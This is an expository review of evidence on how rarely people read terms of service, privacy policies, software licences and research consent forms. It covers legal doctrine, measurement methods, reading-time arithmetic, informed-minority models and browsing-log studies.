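# Agreeing without reading: evidence from terms of service and consent forms

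## How agreeing and reading are defined and measured

People usually have to accept a document before they can open an online account, install a program or join a medical study. The document may run to thousands of words, and accepting it often takes one click on a button marked "I agree". Lawyers, economists, psychologists and medical researchers have tried to measure how many people read what they accept. Their figures vary a lot, partly because they studied different documents and partly because they counted different things as reading.

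When someone installing a photo editor clicks "I agree" beneath its licence, the click alone doesn't establish that she opened the text, read it, understood it or endorsed it. She can read every word of an arbitration clause without knowing that arbitration is a private hearing that replaces a lawsuit. She can learn the main terms from a colleague without opening the licence. She can also click while disliking what she has read. A federal court in Massachusetts described this in a 2002 software case, which the casebook chapter *Consumer and Online Licensing* quotes at its head: "You probably do not agree in your heart of hearts, but you click anyway".

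### The documents and the ways of accepting them

Terms of service set the rules for using a website or app, including how the company and the user will settle disputes. A privacy policy describes what personal data a company collects and what it does with them. A licence agreement, or end-user licence agreement (EULA), states what a buyer may do with software. ProCD, which sold telephone listings on CD-ROM in the 1990s, used one to restrict its cheap consumer edition to non-commercial use. Such licences have since spread beyond software. In 2020 a shopper posted a photograph of one on a bag of seedless grapes, under which the buyer agreed not to propagate the fruit. A consent form describes a study or treatment, and a person signs it or clicks to agree before taking part.

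People traditionally accept a document by signing it. Software sellers could not collect a signature from every buyer, so in the 1980s they began to put a licence under the box's plastic wrapping and to count opening the box and using the program as acceptance. Lawyers called this a shrinkwrap licence, and the online versions are named after it. A person accepts a clickwrap agreement by clicking a button or ticking a box, often without opening the text. A browsewrap agreement is available through a link, and the company claims that it binds anyone who uses the site.

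Courts use finer categories. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, used "clickwrap" only for terms that appear in a pop-up screen before the user clicks. It used "scrollwrap" where the user must first scroll through all the terms, and "sign-in wrap" where the page only links to the terms and warns that some action will count as agreement. The court said that courts routinely enforce clickwrap, usually enforce scrollwrap and consistently refuse to enforce browsewrap, while the enforcement of a sign-in wrap depends on the page's design. One exception is a 2004 case in which another appeals court held a company to browsewrap terms because the company had queried a database every day and admitted knowing the conditions. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, points out that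 the Ninth Circuit had defined these labels differently in an earlier case, and calls the whole taxonomy "trash". For measuring reading, the labels matter less than whether the text appears on the screen by itself or only after a separate click.

### What contract law and research ethics ask for

In the English contract case *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934), a company relied on an order form that excluded every implied warranty. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer, and that it is "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

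American courts reach a similar result through a "duty to read". Ben-Shahar explains in *The Myth of the “Opportunity to Read” in Contract Law* (2008) that this duty is really a presumption. Courts treat people as having read what they accept, while knowing that they mostly haven't, and leave them to find out the terms. The presumption is easier to defend if people had a chance to read them. The ALI Adviser's *Adoption of Standard Contract Terms* sets out a 2017 draft from the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of US law. Under the draft, a standard term usually becomes part of a consumer contract if the consumer receives reasonable notice of it and a reasonable opportunity to review it, and then signifies assent to the transaction. According to the same draft, consumers rarely read standard terms, however businesses disclose them.

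In *Chabolla*, judges applied such a test to an online purchase. Katherine Chabolla bought a subscription to gym classes by going through three screens, each with a line of small print linking to the terms of use. Two judges held that she had not agreed to the arbitration clause in those terms, while the third thought she had agreed three times. They disagreed about how conspicuous the notices were and whether pressing the buttons amounted to clear assent. The test does not depend on whether she had read the terms. Two months later, the court applied it in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025) and again ruled against the company.

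Courts do refuse to enforce some terms. They can strike down a clause as unconscionable, interpret an insurance policy as a reasonable policyholder would expect, or refuse to let small print cancel a spoken promise. McCoy (2025) objects that the emphasis on notice gives firms a perverse incentive, because a firm can print a harsh term in conspicuous type and then cite the type as a defence.

Research ethics sets a higher standard than contract law, where an opportunity to read the terms would settle most disputes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.116* (2019), which governs much US research on human participants, requires consent information in language that the participant can understand. The form must begin with a concise account of the key information and be organised to help the participant see why someone might or might not want to take part. The next section of the rules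 also requires that the signer have an adequate opportunity to read the form. However, the rules do not require anyone to test whether the participant understood it.

Contract lawyers have considered the higher standard of informed consent and mostly rejected it. According to comments to the American Law Institute's text, quoted in Weise (2025), procedures designed to achieve informed consent would bring consumers "relatively little value" and might even burden them with costs. So a website's contract probably stands even if no customer opened the terms, whereas a clinical trial's consent process has failed if no participant understood the risks, however many signed.

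### Five measures and their errors

Reading leaves few traces, so researchers record something near it and infer the rest.

Page access is the easiest measure to record, because a log shows whether someone's browser loaded the text. It overcounts readers, since a person who opens the page and closes it immediately can look the same in the log as one who reads to the end. It is also unreliable when the text appears without the user opening it. In *Specht v. Netscape*, a 2002 case that *Consumer and Online Licensing* reprints, users who installed the Communicator browser automatically saw its licence in a scrolling window, so a log would have recorded all of them as having opened it. The only mention of the licence for a companion program, SmartDownload, was further down the web page than the download button, and four of the plaintiffs swore that they never saw it.

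Dwell time, the length of time a page stays open, sets an upper limit on how long someone could have spent reading it. People leave tabs open while doing other things, so a long dwell time is weak evidence of reading. A very short one does rule out a full reading, at least on that device and occasion, so researchers who use browsing records like to have both access and dwell time.

Other researchers hide an absurd or harmful clause in the text and count how many people notice it. The terms of the fake social network NameDrop, for example, claimed users' first-born children. Someone who objects to such a clause has almost certainly read at least that part of the text. But some people read the clause and don't object, because they take it for a joke or assume that no court would enforce it, and the measure wrongly counts them as non-readers. The result also depends on where the clause appears.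 ClassPass announced its arbitration agreement in capitals in the second paragraph of its terms and put the details in section 18, and a test clause in the second paragraph would catch different people from one in section 18.

A comprehension score is the share of factual questions about a document that a person answers correctly. It comes closest to measuring what matters in research ethics, but it is weak evidence of reading because people also draw on prior knowledge and what they learn from conversation. US research rules allow an investigator to read the consent form aloud, or to present its contents orally and have the participant sign a short form, so a participant may score well having read almost nothing. The only way to separate these sources of knowledge is to ask the same questions of similar people who never saw the document.

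The score also depends on the kind of test. *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) cites earlier work in which a score of 35 to 40% on a fill-in-the-blank test corresponded to about 75% on a multiple-choice test.

Self-report is cheap to collect, and it is the only one of the five measures that can cover years of past behaviour. It depends on memory, candour and what the respondent means by "read", which may be a glance at the headings. People probably overstate how much they read, because responsible adults are expected to read before signing. Admissions of not reading, such as Chief Justice John Roberts's about consumer licences, are therefore more believable than claims of reading. A tick beside "I have read and agree" hardly counts as self-report. Netscape's installer, for instance, stopped unless the user clicked "Yes", so the click mostly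 showed that the user wanted the browser.

Page access and self-report tend to overcount readers, while a hidden clause tends to undercount them. If all three measures show very little reading, that is better evidence than a huge sample on any one of them.

### Reading-time arithmetic

Dwell time becomes useful once it is set against the length of the text. Take an invented agreement of 6,000 words and a reader who manages 240 words a minute. A full reading takes 6,000 ÷ 240 = 25 minutes. Someone who stays for 60 seconds can have read at most 240 words, which is 4% of the text. In general:

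largest share read = reading rate × time on the page ÷ length of the text

The rate of 240 words a minute is well supported. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. The one-minute visitor would read 5% of the invented agreement at 300 words a minute and just under 3% at 175, so the choice of rate hardly matters for a visit this short. It matters more when the visit lasts about as long as the agreement takes to read. For example, a fast reader could finish in 22 minutes, but an average reader could not.

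The average probably overstates how fast the general public reads, because most of the participants were university students. In one study that tested both groups, the students read 248 words a minute and a community sample read 218. *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* calculates reading times for hospital forms using 200 words a minute. At that rate, the invented agreement would take half an hour to read.

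A person could also skim the agreement. Brysbaert reports an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning, which means searching a text for particular words. At that speed, a person would cover about 11% of the agreement in a minute. That may be enough to find the word "refund", but it isn't reading in the sense that the 4% figure measures.

### Reading grade level

A text can be short enough to finish and still too hard to follow. The usual index of difficulty is the reading grade level, the US school grade that a reader needs in order to follow the text. The most common formula comes from Kincaid and colleagues, who derived it for the US Navy:

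grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An invented term in legal style might read, "The company may terminate your account immediately, without prior notification, if you violate any provision of this agreement." It has 18 words and 40 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 17.7, beyond a four-year college degree. A plain version is "We can close your account at once, with no warning, if you break any of these rules." It has 17 words and 20 syllables, which gives a grade of 4.9. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing. They are also nearly the same length, so almost all of the difference in grade comes from the longer words in the legal version.

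Real documents tend to be hard to read. In *Readability of health research informed consent forms*, a study of forms from Tanzania's national research ethics committee, the median reading grade was 10.1 and 89% of the forms were above grade 8. Software licences are also hard to read. A 2013 study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor, excerpted in *Consumer and Online Licensing*, followed the licences of 264 firms from 2003 to 2010. The licences grew considerably longer, and the average one stayed as hard to read as an article in a scientific journal.

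Flesch-Kincaid grades are less precise than their decimals suggest. Kincaid and colleagues fitted the formula to 18 passages from training manuals, which 531 Navy enlisted personnel read with every fifth word missing. They assigned a passage to a grade when half the people who read at that grade could fill in at least 35% of the blanks. A score of grade 10 therefore doesn't mean that tenth-graders understand the whole text. Kincaid and colleagues also put the accuracy of such formulas at about one grade either way. The formula judges words by their syllables, so it treats "lien" and "tort" as easy, and a drafter can lower the grade by splitting sentences without making the terms any clearer.

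## Why skipping the text can be a reasonable choice

An average reader needs 25 minutes for a 6,000-word agreement. Whether that time is well spent depends on what she can do with what she learns. Reading pays only if:

chance that the text contains something that matters × chance that finding it changes what she does × value of the change > cost of her time

Suppose a customer is about to accept the terms of service for a photo editor. She values her time at $12 an hour, so the 25 minutes it takes to read them cost her $5. She thinks there is a 10% chance that they contain a clause that would cost her $100, such as a renewal charge. If she could ask the seller to remove the clause, and expected an 80% chance of success, reading would be worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $100 = $8. That is more than the $5 cost, so she should read the terms.

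But software sellers don't negotiate with individual customers, so she can only accept the whole agreement or go without the program. If the program is worth $80 more to her than its price, refusing an agreement with the clause saves her $100 but loses her $80, for a net gain of $20. If she would actually refuse only half the time, perhaps because she has a deadline, reading is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 = $1, and she should skip it. If the program were worth $120 more than its price, she would accept it even with the clause, and reading would be worth nothing. A rival with better terms would make reading worth more, but she would have to read the rival's agreement too.

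Ben-Shahar calls reading "pointless" because a customer who finds a bad term can't cross it out and has little hope of a better contract elsewhere. He contrasts boilerplate with the warning on a packet of medicine, which takes seconds to read and can prevent real harm. He also points out that many other people have bought the product under the same contract and seem happy enough, so it probably contains nothing important.

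### When sellers expect nobody to read

Katz (1990), in *Your Terms or Mine?*, reached a bleaker result by modelling the contract as a game between buyers and sellers. Badawi (2014), in *Rationality's Reach*, explains the reasoning. If buyers read the terms, a seller would choose terms that left them only just willing to buy, which for the photo editor means adding clauses that cost the buyer almost $80. A buyer who spends $5 to discover this ends up worse off than if she hadn't read the terms, so buyers stop reading. Once sellers realise that, they compete on price alone and cut the quality of the terms to the legal minimum, because that is the cheapest way to lower the price. Buyers expect the minimum, so they aren't deceived, but they can't get better terms even if they are willing to pay for them.

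Lawyers have often assumed that holding people to terms they haven't read encourages them to read. In Katz's model, the rule barely encourages reading because it does nothing to make reading worthwhile.

Later models soften or restore this result, depending on what they assume about sellers. Badawi reports that Yeon-Koo Che and Albert Choi found that some sellers will offer good contracts if some buyers can read them with little effort. Abraham Wickelgren found that the original result returns if sellers can make their contracts longer. Lengthening a contract is easy because, as Rasmusen (2001) observes in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, fine print takes little effort to write but a lot to read. He argues that the effort of reading can even keep out clauses that would benefit both sides.

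### What it would cost to read everything

People face hundreds of such documents a year. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take Americans to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The median policy among 75 popular sites was 2,514 words long, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that a person visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading every policy would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Their low and high estimates were 181 and 304 hours a year.

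The number of sites is the weakest input. The ratings company Nielsen had only weekly and monthly counts, so McDonald and Cranor scaled these up to a year by assuming that browsing overlaps from month to month about as much as from week to week. Skimming would save less time than one might expect. In an online test, 212 people looked for a company's street address, which was always near the end of the policy, and a typical participant took about six minutes.

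McDonald and Cranor then priced the reading time, valuing an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average wage, or $4.48, and an hour at work at twice the wage, or $35.86. The cost came to $3,534 a person and $781 billion for the country, three times what Americans spent on online shopping in 2007. These dollar figures are less certain than the hours because they depend heavily on where people read. About $2,800 of the $3,534 comes from the third of policies that people would read at work. Someone who read all 1,462 at home would lose time worth about $1,090.

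Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, updated the estimate using 56,416 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021. The average policy grew from 1,146 words in 2000 to 2,159 in 2011 and 4,191 in 2021. The average 2021 policy takes 17 minutes to read, and reading the policies of 1,462 sites would take over 400 hours a year. Microsoft's policy alone would take two and a half hours. Wagner kept the 2008 estimate of the number of sites, so the increase comes from longer policies, not changes in browsing. Her figure for 2008 is 190 hours, which differs from McDonald and Cranor's probably because she used a different and larger sample of policies. By her own figures, which are the fairer comparison, reading time more than doubled in 13 years.

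Privacy policies have grown longer, partly because of laws meant to inform people. Policies that mention the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, grew by an average of 928 words between March and June 2018, when the law took effect. Policies also became harder to read. Reading each policy once a year would not keep anyone up to date, because about 20% of sites changed their policies in any given month between 2005 and 2017.

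Hardly anyone could read everything they agree to. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) quotes Cranor, who reads privacy policies for her research, as saying that she doesn't spend 244 hours a year on them. But the yearly total doesn't show that skipping any particular policy is sensible. Ten minutes of leisure is worth about 75 cents at McDonald and Cranor's rate, while a 1% chance of avoiding a $100 loss is worth $1. The main reason to skip a single policy is therefore that the reader can do little about what she finds.

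### How a few readers could protect everyone

In Katz's model, nobody reads and the terms are as bad as the law allows. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, had argued that a minority of careful buyers can protect the rest, an idea now known as the informed-minority argument. They focused mainly on prices. Some people visit several shops before they buy a clothes dryer, while others buy from the first shop they enter. A shop in a mass market can't cheaply tell these customers apart, so it makes everyone the same offer. If it raises its price, it earns more from the people who don't compare but loses the people who do. When enough people compare, the loss outweighs the gain, and even a careless buyer gets the competitive price.

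Senator Paul Douglas, who championed a US law on the disclosure of interest rates, thought 10% of consumers could keep sellers in a market in check. A national commission put the figure between a third and a half. According to Schwartz and Wilde, who later derived a threshold, neither gave a justification.

Suppose each shop sells s dryers at price p, pays c for each dryer and has fixed costs of F. Competition lowers the price until the shop just covers its costs, so s × (p − c) = F. Now one shop raises its price to L, the most that any buyer will pay. It loses the share X of its customers who compare, and keeps (1 − X) × s of them. The increase brings no profit if:

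(1 − X) × s × (L − c) ≤ F

which rearranges to:

X ≥ 1 − F ÷ [s × (L − c)]

In Schwartz and Wilde's example, a dryer costs the shop $200 and sells for $400, and buyers will pay up to $500. Fixed costs are $200 per dryer, so the threshold share of customers who compare prices is 1 − 200 ÷ 300, or one third. At $400, a shop with 300 customers makes 300 × $200 = $60,000, which just covers its fixed costs. At $500 it makes $300 on each dryer, so it needs 200 customers to make the same amount. If 100 of the 300 compare prices and buy elsewhere, the shop gains nothing by raising its price. If only 50 do, it keeps 250 customers and makes $75,000.

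Surveys from the period found that at least 35% of people buying such appliances visited two or more shops, so Schwartz and Wilde thought a market like this one would probably be competitive. The one-third threshold depends on how much buyers are willing to pay, and it would rise to 60% if they would pay up to $700.

A simpler condition covers contract terms. Let m be the seller's profit on each sale with bad terms, and k the extra cost per sale of offering good ones. Let r be the share of buyers who read, and d the share of those readers who refuse to buy on bad terms. A seller with good terms makes m − k from every buyer. A seller with bad terms makes m, but loses a fraction r × d of its buyers. Good terms are the better choice if:

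m − k ≥ m × (1 − r × d)

which rearranges to:

r ≥ k ÷ (m × d)

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen applied a fuller version of this condition to software. They put the cost of good terms at about 20% of the product's price, based on what 42 software companies charged for maintenance and support. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so m is close to the full price. This means 20% of buyers must read the terms if every reader refuses bad ones, or 40% if only half of readers do.

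The refusal rate d also affects the buyer's decision about whether to read, because it is the chance that finding a bad clause changes what she does. A buyer who would accept the bad terms anyway gives the seller no reason to improve them, even if she reads carefully. A take-it-or-leave-it offer therefore weakens the informed minority's influence by giving people less reason to read and by making those who do read less likely to walk away.

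Judges have used the argument too. Bakos and colleagues recount that Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced the licence in the case about ProCD's telephone listings, reasoning that competition among vendors, rather than judges who revise contracts, protects consumers.

The protection that readers give non-readers depends on two further assumptions. The first is that sellers can't treat readers differently, but a company can write harsh terms for everyone and relax them for customers who complain. The second is that readers want the same terms as non-readers. Clayton Gillette, whom Bakos and colleagues cite, considers this second assumption the most difficult issue. A business customer's lawyer, for instance, may check a licence for limits on commercial use and ignore the renewal charge that would hurt a home user.

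### Where the readers would come from

If skipping the text is reasonable for each buyer, it is unclear why 20% of them would read it. Melvin Eisenberg objected in 1995 that most people will find it irrational to study any given form, and Victor Goldberg added in 1997 that a seller may gain more from non-readers than it loses from readers. Ben-Shahar calls the remaining reader the "One-In-a-Thousand", which is close to the share of readers that Bakos and colleagues found in browsing records.

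Schwartz and Wilde's assumption about why some buyers compare prices applies poorly to contract terms. In earlier models, buyers stopped searching once visiting another shop wasn't worth the trouble, and every shop ended up charging the maximum price. Schwartz and Wilde avoided this result by assuming that some people visit several shops whatever they find, because they enjoy shopping or have already made the trip into town. But few people enjoy reading arbitration clauses, and a second licence takes as long to read as the first.

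Schwartz and Wilde recognised part of this problem, accepting that comparing terms is harder than comparing prices and that sellers could compete on price while hiding harsh terms in fine print. In a market like the one for dryers, they would presume that an obscure term exploits buyers if more than a third of comparison shoppers ignore terms. If a third of buyers compare and two thirds of those look at the terms, the informed minority is about 22% of all buyers.

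Buyers who would benefit if a minority read the terms may still prefer to leave the reading to others. Hillman and Rachlinski (2002), in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, expected the internet to make it easier to become informed, but thought that free-riding would still leave too few informed buyers. Suppose a $50 program has 1,000 buyers, and good terms are worth $15 to each of them and cost the seller $10 a copy. By the condition above, 200 readers would be enough to secure those terms. They would spend $1,000 worth of time and create $5,000 of value. But one buyer's reading changes the terms only if exactly 199 others read. If fewer do, the terms stay bad, and if more do, the terms are good without her. Otherwise, she gains only the small benefit of protecting herself, which for the photo editor was worth $1 and took $5 worth of time.

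Hillman and Rachlinski doubted that such calculations alone could explain how rarely people read. They thought the market should sometimes produce enough readers to discipline businesses, so they also looked for social and cognitive causes.

Some people may also read the text without understanding it. In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, Benoliel and Becher (2019) found that sign-in-wrap contracts were as hard to read as texts that aren't usually written for the general public. A reader who can't recognise a bad clause spends the time reading but gets none of the benefit. Russell Korobkin argued in 2003 that even buyers who inform themselves weigh only a few features of a product, so sellers can safely worsen the others.

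Skipping the text is reasonable only for someone who has a realistic idea of what it says. Oren Bar-Gill, whose book Badawi reviews, argues that some consumers ignore unread terms or naively assume that they are favourable, and so buy more than they should. A realistic non-reader assumes that the terms favour the seller and decides whether the product is still worth its price. Badawi suspects that the effort of reading does more harm than misplaced optimism, since it affects every buyer. But browsing logs don't show whether a non-reader is realistic or naive, so a low rate of reading is not evidence that people are choosing sensibly.

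### Predictions about length, stakes and repetition

These accounts predict different effects from shortening a text. On the cost-benefit account, modest cuts should change little and drastic ones a lot. Reading the photo editor's agreement was worth $1 to the buyer and cost her $5. At 3,000 words it would cost $2.50, so she should still skip it, but at 600 words it would cost 50 cents and she should read it. If Katz is right that reading a take-it-or-leave-it contract gains the buyer nothing, she should skip even the 600-word version. If the main obstacle is difficulty, a shorter text will help only if it is also easier to follow.

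Higher stakes should lead to more reading when people can act on what they learn. Someone deciding whether to join a clinical trial can refuse, and a bad outcome could harm her far more than losing $100 would, so she has much more reason to read than a software buyer does. If people skip documents out of habit, we would expect them to skip consent forms about as often as software licences.

Repetition could make people read more or less. Someone who will accept the same terms every month should read them the first time and rarely again, because one reading covers many uses. Someone who faces a stream of different documents has less time for each. Every document she accepts without harm also lowers her estimate of the chance that the next one contains anything important, so she should read less as she goes on, even if she began carefully. If people free-ride on others' reading, each member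 of a group that signs the same document should read less as the group grows.

The informed-minority model also predicts that sellers will offer costly good terms only where the share of readers is near the threshold. If they offer such terms where almost nobody reads, they must have another reason, such as concern for their reputation.

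## Records of who opens the text and how long they stay

Lawyers and economists argued for thirty years about whether an informed minority protects other buyers, with little idea of how many buyers read the terms. Bakos and colleagues tried to count them using browsing records, which show what people did on their own computers when nobody was asking them about contracts. In a 2009 working paper, they reported that one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened the licence, and that those who did usually left within half a minute. They calculated that about 20% of buyers would have to read the terms before good terms recovered their cost.

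### How many software shoppers open the licence

An online research company had recruited a panel of US households by dialling random telephone numbers. The households agreed to install a program that logged the address of every web page they visited and the time they spent there. In January 2007 the panel contained 92,411 households, which loaded 461 million pages. Bakos and colleagues selected the visits that 45,091 households made to the websites of 66 software companies, 56 that sold programs and 10 that gave them away. They then collected every licence they could find on those websites and looked for the licences' addresses in the logs.

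Many people visit a software company's website with no intention of buying anything. They may want a manual, help with a fault, or to watch the "Mac vs. PC" commercials. Counting them as shoppers who ignored the licence would make reading look rarer than it is. Bakos and colleagues therefore excluded visits that went only to support forums and similar pages, and used three definitions of a shopping visit. The loosest required two page views, the next required five, and the strictest required the visitor to start a secure checkout.

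They also defined a visit in two ways. In the first, a visit was a single session, which ended after 30 minutes without activity. In the second, it was all of a person's sessions at one company during the month, since people often return several times before they buy. Under both definitions, a licence page that stayed open for one second counted as read, so an accidental click could count as reading.

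At the 56 companies that sold software, the counts were as follows:

| Shopping visit | Single sessions | With a licence view | Visits combined by month | With a licence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pages viewed | 120,545 | 55 (0.05%) | 63,272 | 53 (0.08%) |
| At least five pages viewed | 67,769 | 50 (0.07%) | 40,697 | 49 (0.12%) |
| Checkout started | 5,509 | 5 (0.09%) | 3,534 | 6 (0.17%) |

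The usual figure of one or two readers per thousand comes from the monthly data under the two stricter definitions. The single-session rate under the loosest definition is about one licence view per 2,200 visits.

These percentages rest on very few people. Six licence views among 3,534 checkouts are compatible with a true rate between about 0.06% and 0.37%. The definition of a shopper matters more. Bakos and colleagues calculated an extreme case, which assumes that everyone who neither opened the licence nor started a checkout was never shopping. That leaves 49 readers among 3,577 shoppers, or 1.37%, which is still far below 20%.

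Most of the 55 people who opened a licence can't have read much of it. The median view lasted 29 seconds, and the licences averaged 2,277 words. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person can read 115 words in 29 seconds, or 5% of the average licence, and would need nearly ten minutes to read it all. The 55 views had a mean of 48 seconds and a standard deviation of 45, so none can have lasted longer than about 6.3 minutes. That is too short to finish a licence of average length on the screen, even at 300 words a minute.

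To see whether shoppers had learned about the terms elsewhere, Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular websites that were likely to discuss licences or software quality, such as Consumer Reports and Ars Technica. In 148,552 shopping sessions, including those at companies that gave software away, three people opened a page about licence terms on these sites. Two were downloading a program that scans licences for worrying clauses, and the third was looking at a spoof licence.

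The panel may not represent the public perfectly, because its members had let a company record everything they did online and may have been less wary of small print than most people. But other buyers would have to open licences more than a hundred times as often as the panel did to reach 20%, and a difference that large is hard to believe.

A more important limit of the working paper is that opening the licence was always optional. Bakos and colleagues wanted to measure who chose to look, so they left out sellers that made buyers click "I agree" during checkout. Their figures therefore describe browsewrap, and the clickwrap agreements that most people think of as "the terms" need separate evidence.

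The 2014 version in the *Journal of Legal Studies* uses a different sample, of 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies, so its figures should not be mixed with the 2009 figures. Bakos and colleagues again found that one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence, and that most of those who opened it read only a small part. Because the licence was so easy to reach, they concluded that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it.

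### Who the few readers were

If people decide whether to read by weighing the time and effort against the benefits, they should read more often where they expect trouble. The working paper offers some support for this. Visitors opened the licence in 0.14% of sessions at companies that gave software away, about three times the rate at companies that sold it. Bakos and colleagues suggest that people suspect a catch in a free product. Across all companies, shoppers were more likely to open the licence when the company had low revenue or expensive products.

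Other results fit less well. Publicly traded companies had more licence views than private ones of similar size, although one might expect people to trust public companies more. Among shoppers who had started a checkout, higher prices were associated with fewer licence views. That last estimate deserves little weight because the model has seven explanatory variables and only five or six licence views to explain. The viewing rates in all these comparisons are tiny.

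Traffic counts from British public bodies cover everyone who visited a site, so they avoid the problem of an unrepresentative panel. For *Does anyone read privacy notices?* (2018), the law firm Linklaters used freedom of information requests to ask how many visitors had opened the privacy notice, mostly in 2017. The share was 0.04% at Channel 4, a broadcaster with 74 million visitors, and about 0.007% at the British Library. The highest rates were 0.96% at the British Council and 0.45% at the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, whose visitors are presumably more interested in privacy than most.

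These visitors were not about to buy or sign anything, so they had even less reason to look than the software shoppers did. Visitors to the British Library's 3,420-word notice stayed for an average of 76 seconds, enough to read about 9% of it. Visitors to the Financial Ombudsman Service's 154-word notice stayed for 36 seconds, almost enough to read all of it. So people who choose to open a very short notice may well read it. However, the bodies have different visitors as well as different notices, and only a randomised test can isolate the effect of length.

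### Making the licence harder to miss

In 2009 the American Law Institute approved principles for software contracts that urged online sellers to use clickwrap, partly in the hope that more buyers would read the terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2011), in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, used the same browsing records to test whether clickwrap had that effect. She kept the 56 companies that sold software with browsewrap licences and added 25 that made buyers click "I agree", for a sample of 81 sellers and 47,399 households.

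Of the 25 clickwrap sellers, which required explicit agreement, 22 put a link to the licence beside the "I agree" box. Shoppers see that box only at checkout, so the fairest comparison is between shoppers who started to check out. Of these, 2 of 381 opened the licence at the clickwrap sellers, compared with 4 of 4,485 at the browsewrap sellers.

In her abstract, Marotta-Wurgler describes clickwrap licences as "approximately 0.36 percent more likely to be viewed". The figure is in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. It is the average of six differences in viewing rates between the two kinds of licence, one for each combination of three definitions of a shopper and two ways of counting visits. The smallest difference was 0.04 points (0.07% minus 0.03%) and the largest was 1.32 points (1.46% minus 0.14%). A rise of 0.36 points would mean one more reader for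 every 278 shoppers.

Shoppers opened the clickwrap licences between two and ten times as often as the browsewrap ones, depending on the definition, but even a tenfold increase from 0.14% leaves the rate below 1.5%.

Even the 0.36-point average is uncertain. The largest of the six differences depends on 3 licence views among 205 shoppers, and without the two checkout comparisons the average falls to 0.09 points. When Marotta-Wurgler allowed for differences between companies, products and shoppers, clickwrap appeared to reduce viewing by 0.2 points under the looser definitions. At the checkout it appeared to increase viewing by 0.7 points, but not statistically significantly. She also reports 40 browsewrap licence views for the same 120,545 visits in which the 2009 working paper reports 55. It is unclear whether a clickwrap link raises viewing at all, but fairly clear that any increase is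 small.

The remaining three clickwrap sellers showed the full licence in a scrolling box, the design the American Law Institute preferred. Everyone who reached the checkout "opened" these licences, so only the time on the page is useful as evidence of reading. The median was 65 seconds in the single-session data. An average reader could cover about 11% of a 2,300-word licence in that time, but these shoppers also had to enter personal details, such as a billing address or a card number, on the same page.

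Installation logs measure time spent on the licence more directly, because the installer shows it on its own screen. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro examined logs from about 2,500 people installing consumer software. The median time on the licence screen was six seconds, enough to read about 24 words. He estimated that no more than 8% of users stayed for two minutes, which he considered a fast time for reading the whole licence. These people had volunteered to give the software company feedback, so they were probably more interested in the product than the average customer.

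A more direct prompt can lead many more people to open the text. In *Digital Nudges for Privacy Awareness*, Bergram, Gjerlufsen and colleagues (2020) studied IKEA Place, an app that uses a phone's camera to show how furniture would look in a room. On first opening, the app asked users how much they wanted to know about its terms and privacy policy, and offered three buttons, "Nothing really", "Just the highlights" and "Everything". The app had 81,431 active users over three weeks in 2019. Of the choices they made, 54% were for "Nothing really", 20% for "Just the highlights" and 26% for "Everything".

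The share of users who asked for the full text, 26%, is far higher than the rates for software licences. But only 11% of those who asked for it scrolled through at least half, which is about 3% of all users. Counting only page access would have overstated the number who got halfway by a factor of nine. Scrolling is also a generous measure of reading, since a person can scroll to the bottom of a page in a second or two.

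About 77% of the people who looked at the highlights went straight on and accepted, compared with 92% of those who chose to see everything and 97.5% of those who chose to see nothing. The app held users on each of four highlight screens for a fixed time, and Bergram and colleagues suspect that this delay annoyed people. The figures also count anyone who went back to choose another button as having dropped out, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that a summary makes people think twice.

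Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that software shoppers who opened a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. The typical reader stayed about half a minute and may never have reached the terms that favoured the seller, so the finding is better evidence of how little these shoppers read than of what they would tolerate if they knew the terms. The distinction matters because if informed readers didn't mind bad terms, even a large minority of them would have no effect on sellers.

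### Consent forms in online research

Participants in an online study see the consent form automatically, much as people installing a program see its licence. But participants can close the page without losing something they have paid for, so they should be somewhat more willing to read the form.

*Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* combines timings from seven studies of 7,378 people from three participant panels. Between 6% and 8.9% of them stayed long enough to have read the form, depending on how strict the criterion was, and another 17.8% stayed long enough to have skimmed it. These are upper limits, so at least 73% of participants did not stay long enough to skim.

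The share who could have read the form is close to Sauro's upper limit of 8% for software installers. The two figures use different texts and different cut-offs, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, they provide no evidence that being free to refuse made people much more careful. They also don't show how people behave when the stakes are high, because most online studies ask participants to spend a few minutes answering harmless questions.

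In the general population, only older people were more likely to read the form. *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* raises the possibility that reading has declined over the past decade. A decline would fit the idea that people read less as they accept more documents without harm. Researchers who need participants to know something should tell them again after the consent form.

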